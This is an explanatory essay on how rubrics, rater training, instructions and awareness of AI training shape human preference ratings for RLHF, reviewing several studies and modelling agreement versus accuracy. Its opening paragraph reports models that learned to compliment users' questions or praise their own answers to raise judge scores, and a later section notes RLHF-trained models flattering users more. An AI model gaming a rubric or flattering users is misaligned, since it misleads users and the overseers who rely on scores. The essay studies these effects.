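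Training puts more pressure on a rubric than rating does, because a rater reads answers that already exist, while training searches for answers that raise the total. In the driving-test example, suppose the model learns to add detail that gains 2 points for completeness but loses 3 for tact. The rubric total rises by 6, but the rater who gives tact a weight of 4 finds the answer 6 points worse.

A model can also get a high score from the judge without meeting the criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) describes models that learned to open by complimenting the user's question or to praise their own answers, which could raise their scores without helping the user. The researchers added a rubric that penalises these habits, but this approach only works for habits that someone has already noticed.

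## Training raters to follow a standard

A rubric lists the qualities a rater should look for, but she has to decide what each one means. Training adds practice with feedback. She judges an example, learns which verdict the trainer wanted, and repeats this with new examples until her verdicts usually match the trainer's. Suppose the rubric lists clarity, and she thinks a numbered list is always clearer than a paragraph. With only the rubric, she will keep rating lists as clearer. If a trainer marks three of these verdicts wrong, her understanding of "clear" will change, even if neither of them could write down the new meaning.

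Training is more powerful than written criteria but harder to inspect, because after twenty corrections a rater may know what the trainer wants without being able to state a rule that she or anyone else could object to. Developers who screen applicants by agreement look for people who already give the wanted answers, whereas training tries to teach raters to give those answers.

### What a path earned and how well it was driven

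Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. Researchers more often look for a formula that better describes how people already choose.

The study used a driving game in which people compare two short paths. A delivery car loses a point for every move, gains a point for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the game. Suppose the goal is six moves away and both paths are three moves long. One path heads away from the goal and picks up a coin on its last move. The other heads straight for the goal but ends three moves short of it.

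The partial return of a path is the total of the rewards it has collected so far:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + r₃

Regret, which is not a feeling here, measures how much worse a path's decisions were than the best ones available. In a game without chance, it is:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the most a perfect driver could still earn from a given position. From the start, a perfect driver would make six moves and earn 50 − 6 = 44.

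| | Coin path | Goal path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Most the car could still earn | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible final score | 39 | 44 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Two people who value coins, moves and goals identically could still disagree about which path is better. If one judges by partial return and the other by regret, the first favours the coin path by 1 point and the second favours the goal path by 5. Under the formula that reward models use for answers, the first person will choose the coin path 73% of the time, and the second will choose the goal path 99% of the time.

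In games of chance, regret measures a decision by its expected result rather than by luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning has a higher partial return than losing, but buying the ticket is a poor decision when measured by regret.

Most RLHF for language models compares single answers, for which the two measures largely coincide, but they can differ over longer tasks. For example, a rater who sees the first hour of a coding agent's work could judge what it has finished or how well placed it is to finish the rest.

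### Showing the number, teaching it or asking for it

Everyone in the study first learned the game's rules and rewards by playing. In one experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw only the paths. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of paths and said which path in each pair showed better behaviour. Nobody told them to use the figures. A developer couldn't show raters these figures in a real project, because calculating them requires knowing the reward that the ratings are meant to reveal.

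The training experiment had ten people in each group, who compared 50 pairs each. The partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far" and practised on three paths. They then went through three rounds of six pairs:

- They compared the first six without guidance.
- They read the rule and a worked example, then compared six more and got an explanation after each one.
- They read a warning against other ways of choosing, such as favouring a van that looked likely to score more later, and compared the last six with feedback.

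The regret group did the same with the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two paths from the same starting point the same way regret does. A control group learned the game but not a rule for choosing between paths.

Another experiment trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a different one, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the rewards have different values. A further experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage people to use partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage them to use regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

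The researchers measured conformity as the share of choices that matched what the target rule prescribed. To test the learned reward, they fitted a reward function to the choices, computed the best way to drive according to it, and scored that driving by the game's true rewards. They counted how often the score was above 0.9, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

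| What changed | Target rule | Conformity: control group, influenced group | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 48.6%, 75.3% | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9%, 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7%, 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8%, 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0%, 86.3% | Better |
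| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9%, 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8%, 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9%, 68.7% | Better |

The researchers judged the last column by comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

Training clearly raised conformity to partial return, but the trained groups also answered a different question. The control group said which path they preferred, while people trained on partial return said which had "the highest score so far". That question has a correct answer, which people could have found by arithmetic for many of the pairs without any training in how to choose. The experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of asking about the score directly.

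The groups were also very small, and the statistical tests treated each choice as separate evidence even though ten people made about 500 of them. The researchers replaced participants who failed a test of the game's rules or preferred a path ending in disaster. They removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret training may have taught people the game better, or the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

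Rewording the question is the easiest of these methods, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the car to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the rewards collected and the value of the car's final position, including any luck along the way. The choices moved only slightly towards that standard, but significantly towards regret.

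### Better conformity, worse rewards

Ten people learned to judge by partial return and did so more often than the control group. But an algorithm that assumed partial return learned less from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, but their summary of results lists this case as worse.

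They attribute the failure to a weakness in partial return. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly adds 5 points to the reward for every move. If two paths have three moves each, both gain 15 points, so the gap between them stays the same and the mistaken rewards fit the raters' choices as well as the correct ones. But an ordinary move now earns 4 points instead of losing 1, so the computer scores more by driving around forever than by reaching the goal.

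Pairs in which one path ends early can reveal this mistake, because the shorter path gains fewer of the extra points. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included an early ending. The researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early, and calculated the answers from the true rewards. An algorithm that assumed partial return then more often learned to drive well, whichever group's choices it used.

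The control group had compared the same pairs, so the missing comparisons can't fully explain why the trained group did worse. Untrained people seem to have paid attention to where the car was heading, since their choices matched regret 69% of the time and partial return only 54%. Their choices could therefore carry information about the goal even when neither path reached it. The trained group had learned to ignore that information. Consistent with this, the choices of people trained on regret produced good driving even when the algorithm assumed partial return, though the researchers leave the reason for future work.

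In the spaceship game, training people to use regret did not change how often their preferences matched it, yet the reward learned from those preferences improved. The researchers suspect that the training tired people out. Those trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the quantity they had learned. The control group's preferences also matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

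A developer who tested only whether raters had learned the rule would have approved the partial-return training and rejected the regret training in the spaceship game. Both decisions would have been wrong, judging by the reward the algorithm learned.

### Whether the values stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their methods as changing how people express their values in choices, without changing the values. That is a reasonable assumption in the game, because the researchers supplied the values by telling everyone what a coin and the goal were worth. They also considered whether their methods had simply helped people understand the rewards. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both formulas best, but no group's choices did in the main experiments.

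Even in the game, people could follow a rule without agreeing with it. After the training experiment, they rated how often they agreed that the path favoured by their rule was better, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship game, people who had learned partial return followed it in 86% of choices but rated their agreement at 4.8. Some of them were evidently applying the trainer's rule instead of their own judgement, much like the student who priced a bet at 399 just to look rational.

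No one gives raters a table of points for a condolence message or a lesson. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an equation. One reply solves it, and the other asks a question that would help the student solve it. A rater prefers the question. A trainer then teaches the rater to judge replies only by what they achieve immediately, and she starts to rate the solution higher. She might still care most about learning and be following instructions, or the training might have persuaded her that students need quick answers more than she had thought. Her ratings would be the same in both cases, and there is no record of how much she valued learning before the training.

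For open-ended judgements, the claim that values are fixed is therefore an assumption. The poster experiment gives a reason to doubt it, because writing down reasons changed which posters students took home, even though no trainer told them which reasons were right.

Raters' choices can also change because they learn something about the model. Regret assumes that the car will drive perfectly after the path ends. A path that stops next to a hazard, on the shortest route to the goal, is excellent if the driver is perfect but alarming if the driver is clumsy. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In simulations, the agent often learned less well when raters assumed it would act perfectly. A developer who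 trains raters to judge by regret would also need to tell them how capable the model is, and update them as it improves.

### What employers learned about training raters

Employers faced a similar problem with managers who rate their staff. Managers often give everyone high scores (leniency) or let one general impression of a person influence every score (halo). Trainers taught managers to avoid both errors, but in 1980 Bernardin and Pence found that this training made ratings less accurate.

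Suppose an employee deserves 8 out of 10 for punctuality, for quality of work and for teamwork. An untrained manager gives her 8, 9 and 8. A trained manager, who has learned to distrust high and similar scores, gives her 5, 8 and 4. The trained manager's scores show no sign of leniency or halo, but they are off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the untrained manager.

Trainees had apparently picked up a new habit of giving lower, more spread-out scores. Bernardin and Buckley suggested in 1981 that trainees may also have been trying to please the experimenters, because the purpose of the training was so obvious. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* likewise describes training as reducing common rating errors but having virtually no effect on accuracy.

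An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If a trainer warns raters that they choose the longer answer too often, the raters may start choosing shorter answers even when those are worse. The win rate for long answers would fall to a level that seems reasonable, and the developer might take this as proof that the bias was gone.

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training as an alternative to listing patterns for raters to avoid. Trainers explain what good and poor performance look like on each quality so that raters come to share a standard. The training usually includes practice and feedback. In *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training*, a study of 174 people, Woehr (1994) found that those who had this training rated performance more accurately.

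Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the research on four kinds of training, including error training and frame-of-reference training. They treated halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy as separate outcomes, so a reduction in leniency did not count as a gain in accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

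Practice may account for much of the benefit of training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the parts of the training and used a more careful control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. Teaching raters the standard made them agree more with each other but did not improve accuracy further. A developer who measured only agreement would have credited the lesson with an improvement in accuracy that came from practice.

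These studies compare raters' scores with a correct rating, which researchers usually get from experts. If the training teaches the experts' standard, raters will move closer to the experts' scores whether that standard is wise or arbitrary. Such training suits the role Coyne calls extension, but a developer who wants to know which jokes people find funny would get only the experts' answer.

### Choosing differently to teach an AI system

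People may adopt a standard without training if they know an AI system will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half knew that their responses would train an AI system they would face in a later session, and they saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. Rejecting an offer cost them little, because the researchers paid out only 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, which comes to 15 cents for a $3 offer.

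Those people might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment, one group trained an AI system that only other people would meet. This group rejected low offers about as often as people training a system they would meet themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the choices people make while training AI don't necessarily reflect their ordinary preferences.

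The change in behavior can continue after the reason for it is gone. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the same game. When people who had trained the AI system returned to play again, they still rejected unfair offers more often, even though they knew that nobody would use their answers for training. The researchers think that rejecting them had become a habit. A rater who moves to a new project might also keep the standard she adopted for the old one.

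It's less clear what people were trying to do. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said participants may not have felt a strong duty to make AI ethical, and the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI system to respond to offers. A calculating player would accept low offers, earning money immediately and teaching the system to accept low offers from that player later. People rejected low offers instead, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition rather than strategy.

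Bargaining over a few cents is very different from judging a chatbot, and none of these experiments used professional raters. But raters in RLHF normally know that they are training a model. A rater who enjoys flattery might give a flattering reply a low score because she thinks a chatbot should be honest. A developer who wanted to know what users like would need a control group of people who don't know about the training, to measure how much that knowledge changes the ratings.

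How much people read about the training may matter too. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports experiments in which people could choose whether to read how their data would train AI. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and behaved much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who chose to read the details rejected more unfair offers, but they may have cared more about fairness to begin with. Raters on one project could differ in the same way depending on who had read the briefing, and a developer who pooled their ratings would see that they disagreed but not why.

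## Telling better measurement from a changed target

Simple arithmetic shows that the same rise in agreement can come with much better or much worse ratings. Yet developers often treat such a rise as proof that an instruction, a rubric or a training course has improved their ratings.

### Two ways to reach the same agreement

Suppose raters score replies for how comforting they are. Let v be the quality the developer wants to measure and e a random error that differs from one rating to the next:

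rating = v + e

In this example, v and e each have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average). Two raters share v but not e. The correlation between their ratings, used here to measure agreement, is the shared variance divided by the total, 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. The correlation between one rating and v is 1 / √2, or 0.71.

The developer then adds an instruction, and raters partly replace their own judgement with a rule, r, such as "longer replies are more comforting". Everyone applies the same rule, and in this example it has nothing to do with v:

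rating = 0.5v + r + e

Suppose r has a variance of 1 and the variance of e falls to 0.25. Halving the weight on v cuts its contribution to the variance to 0.25, so two raters now share 1.25 of a total variance of 1.5. Their agreement rises to 1.25 / 1.5, or 0.83, but the correlation between each rater's ratings and v falls to 0.5 / √1.5, or 0.41.

Another instruction might only make raters more careful. If v stays the same and the variance of e falls from 1 to 0.2, agreement is 1 / 1.2, which is also 0.83. This time the correlation with v rises to 0.91.

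| | Agreement | One rating's correlation with v | Average of 5 raters | Average of 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 | over 0.99 |
| Rule partly replaces judgement | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Less noise | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Averaging removes e but not r, which is in every rating, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.45 however many raters the developer hires. The instruction that reduces noise is useful mainly because it saves money, since one careful rater does as well as five of the original ones.

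Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. If errors are independent, a rating's correlation with v can't exceed the square root of the agreement, which is 0.71 when agreement is 0.50 and 0.91 when it is 0.83. High agreement is therefore necessary for very accurate individual ratings but doesn't guarantee them. The model also assumes that everyone shares one v. If raters have different tastes, low agreement may be the correct result.

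*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares AI judges with nine human raters, whose scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The researchers conclude that differences between the raters are unlikely to explain why the AI judges disagreed with them. That conclusion is reasonable, but nine people following the same rule could agree just as closely.

Comparing random halves of the data, a common check on averaged ratings, has the same limit. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people like advertisements in chatbot replies, compared the preferences estimated from each half and found a reliability of 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. The researchers claim only that their result is reproducible, which is all that splitting the data can establish. In the example with the shared rule, the averages of two groups of eight raters would correlate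 at about 0.98 with each other but only 0.44 with v.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater can repeat a rule as easily as a preference, so high consistency is no better evidence of a real preference than high agreement is. Low consistency might be more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it can reveal ratings that don't reflect a real preference, and they looked for it in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people each scored 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100.

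Neither project deliberately repeated items, so the researchers used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They collected pairs of texts that the same person had rated and that scored at least 0.9 for similarity in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
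|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures don't fit together well. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, an average difference of 23.7 would require the rest to differ by nearly 60 points or more on average. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined most closely differed by 35 on average. An appendix gives another count at the same similarity threshold, in which 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. The last two figures in the column match that count better.

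The larger count may include different replies to the same prompt, since PRISM's raters scored up to four models' replies to each opening message. Someone who gives a good reply 80 and a bad one 30 is rating properly. The 19.9% figure is therefore safer, and it means that people scored about 80% of near-repeats within 15 points of each other.

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and 44 of those came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 into four types, including "measurement artifacts", where the rating itself went wrong, and genuine preferences that the person had not yet settled.

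| Type | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89, then 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | Cookbook advice for someone who wanted a story: 100, then 50 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, then 1 |
| Unsettled genuine preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement: 63, then 85 |

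The researchers assigned the types by asking what preference could plausibly lie behind the scores. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this as support for their categories, but they had used the content to choose the category, so a strong link was likely from the start. A rater who was careless with the slider could also have given the geocache answer 89 and 15. The researchers also looked only at inconsistent cases, so 25 out of 44 does not estimate the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes.

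Some of the 44 may have been shown together rather than at different times. After the opening message, raters saw two replies from the same model side by side (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Short replies, such as "You're welcome!", could easily be identical. A rater might still move the sliders apart because she thought one reply was supposed to be better. The sliders ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without showing a number, which makes it harder to give the same score twice.

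### Similar prompts that deserve different scores

The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Two similar prompts in the final set may therefore be versions they designed to differ in harm.

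Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. For example, they thought it more harmful to ask what personal details a school records about its pupils than to ask how it records grades. Their results imply that in at least 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered worse. In 31 cases, the rater got the order clearly wrong by the researchers' standard.

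The other three pairs are better evidence because a researcher judged that the two prompts in each pair meant the same thing. People's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. But only one researcher judged whether the prompts were equivalent, and raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so they may have noticed a real difference. For two mild questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

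The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on how inconsistency is defined. The researchers tried replacing the 15-point threshold with one based on how much each person's scores for similar items usually varied. Raising this new threshold from one standard deviation to two cut the rate roughly in half in both datasets, though some inconsistency remained under every definition they used.

### What filtering would change

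Ghafouri and colleagues also report that consistent raters see more harm, which would make inconsistency a bias rather than just noise. For this they used a different measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme with at least five prompts, the researchers compared the spread of a rater's scores with the spread they would expect from a random selection of her scores:

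inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random selection

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

A low ratio doesn't mean that a rater gives the same item the same score twice. Suppose six privacy prompts range from a harmless question to a request for help with stalking. A rater who scores them 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may have judged each one carefully, but her ratio will be high. Another rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 and every money prompt 10 will have a ratio near 0. A rule such as "anything involving children is very harmful" could both lower a rater's ratio and raise her average score. The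 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each request.

To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them had scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing from only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

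Ghafouri and colleagues write that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure appears to be the sum of the two results, 17 and 11 prompts out of 150. Filtering out the less consistent half of raters would account for only 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

The verdicts on these prompts were also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline requests in order to study disagreement. If 52 of 100 raters score a prompt above 50, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict about 46% of the time. Filtering might change far fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

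A verdict can also change without being corrected. In the model, removing inconsistent raters could reduce e, or it could leave a group in which more people follow r. It could also remove people who break a consistency rule on purpose, as some do with the axioms of choice. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting ratings in this way improves reward models.

Some evidence suggests that PRISM's ratings were useful without such a filter. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original raters back two years later to chat with four models whose identities were hidden. Two of the models had learned from the PRISM ratings, one from everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an adjustment for each person. Raters scored them 4.3 and 5.8 points higher out of 100, respectively, than the model they were built from. The original raters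 had received no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and some of their scores were surely noise, but their ratings still reflected enough lasting preference for a model to learn from.

The models also wrote longer first replies, averaging 355 characters compared with 306 for the original model, and people tended to choose longer replies. Once the researchers allowed for length, the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings shrank considerably. Both models also flattered users more and behaved more like friends, which people rewarded in the short term. If the developer wants to help users over months, a shared liking for flattery acts like r, because averaging over many raters preserves it.

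### Asking the same people again

A proper retest repeats the same item after a delay, rather than relying on software to find similar ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. People supplied their own past questions to ChatGPT and compared two answers to each, one of which used stored information about them. Their instructions were to choose the answer they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them compared the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices.

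| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People could also say that the answers were about the same, which counted as a change. If they had picked at random and declared ties as often as participants did in the main data, they would have matched their first choice about 41% of the time. They were clearly more consistent than that, but strong preferences still changed about a quarter of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, and ten people can't represent raters in general.

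Several patterns of choice could produce the 68%. If people chose according to a settled preference 80% of the time and slipped at random the other 20%, two choices would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, ignoring ties. If they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and guessed on the other 64%, their guesses would match half the time, so their choices would also match 36 + 32 = 68% of the time. A clearer instruction might reduce the slips in the first case, but in the second it would have to give people a preference for most of the pairs.

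After the retest, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. This restriction makes the answers steadier, but the test no longer measures how well the model predicts mild preferences, which may be most of those users have between two decent answers.

Comparing how consistently raters repeat their own scores with how well they agree with each other can help separate noise from lasting differences between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were in form and in meaning. They agreed more about form than about meaning. When the same people saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, they gave exactly the same score for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for form in 18. This suggests that their disagreements about meaning came from steady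 differences in how they read the answers, though 24 repeats are too few to confirm it.

How people are asked can matter as much as the delay. In *PRISM-X*, people scored the four models and then ranked them in the same sitting, yet the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. But 92% agreed that a description they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted from AI. They could see the description when they answered, so a wish to appear consistent may have raised that figure.

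### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose a developer recruits raters who bring their own real questions, as in the memory study, and also gives them all a shared set. It randomly assigns each rater to one of four groups: no extra instruction, an instruction to be consistent, a request for written reasons, or a rubric.

Some weeks later, all the raters judge a sample of the same answers again, this time with no extra instruction. The developer also needs a measure that doesn't rely on ratings made under the instruction. For each rater's own questions, it could randomly send her either the answer she chose or the one she rejected, and later ask how satisfied she was and whether she used it. Sending only the chosen answers would not show whether she would have been just as happy with the rejected ones. The developer would have to leave out any answers that could do harm.

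The variance model's predictions differ between the explanations. In the table, the noise in uninstructed ratings always has variance 1. Later satisfaction depends on v, unless the instruction formed a lasting preference, in which case it depends on the new mixture of v and r. In the last row, satisfaction is in standard deviations and scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| | No instruction | Less noise | Rule followed, then dropped | New preference formed and kept |
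|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters in the group | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation between a rater's first score and her retest score | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Correlation between her retest score and an uninstructed rater's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| How much more satisfying the chosen answer is than the rejected one | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 1.03 |

Agreement is the same in all three instructed cases. Retesting people without the instruction shows whether they followed a rule only because they had to, since in that case their new scores don't match their old ones. The retest alone doesn't distinguish less noise from a new preference (0.65 and 0.68), but comparing the retest scores with an uninstructed rater's does. If the instruction only removed noise, people should judge like uninstructed raters again once it is gone.

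A rater might also keep applying a rule out of habit, as people who had trained an AI system kept rejecting unfair offers. On a retest, she would then seem to have formed a new preference. Measuring her satisfaction later should distinguish habit from a new preference, because habit alone would not make her happier with the answer it led her to choose. If she really has come to care about something new, she should be more satisfied, although she might have been just as satisfied by her old standard if nobody had changed it.

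How people use a chatbot may not be a better criterion than what they say about it. In PRISM-X, people's stated favourite was the model they wrote to first, or the one they wrote to most, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Someone may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding her. Asking whether she sent the email it drafted or followed the recipe it gave her would be more informative, and for factual questions the developer can check whether the answer was right.

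The retest would have to be much larger than the one in the memory study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 75% in the share of choices that raters repeat, the developer would need about 650 repeated comparisons in each group, and more if each rater contributes many of them. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5–8% of items within a project adds 5–10% to its cost. Their most thorough design, which includes bringing raters back after one or two weeks, adds more than 50%. Raters who return may also be more consistent than those who don't, so the developer should check that similar people drop out of each group.

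The last step is to train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. The developer shouldn't judge a reward model by how well it predicts its own group. With unlimited data, the model trained on the group following the shared rule would have a correlation of 0.91 with a new rating from that group, while the uninstructed group's model would have a correlation of 0.71 with a new rating from its own. But the shared-rule model would have a correlation of 0.45 with v, while the uninstructed group's model would match v perfectly. In the driving game, raters who learned to judge by the score so far also followed their rule more closely but taught the algorithm less.

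A better test would use each reward model to choose answers for new people, then compare how satisfied those people were later. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* that more consistent reward models produced more useful chatbots. But they measured consistency by whether the model could match an answer to the correct one of two similar questions, such as one about the primary colours of light and one about those of paint. A rater can be perfectly consistent about tact even when there is no correct match of this kind.

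The developer should also train each reward model on several amounts of data, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons. If an instruction only reduced noise, its reward model should do better than the uninstructed group's model with little data, and the gap should shrink as more data averages out more of the uninstructed raters' errors. If the instruction changed what raters were judging, its reward model might still do better with little data, when noise matters most, but then do worse as the amount of data grows.
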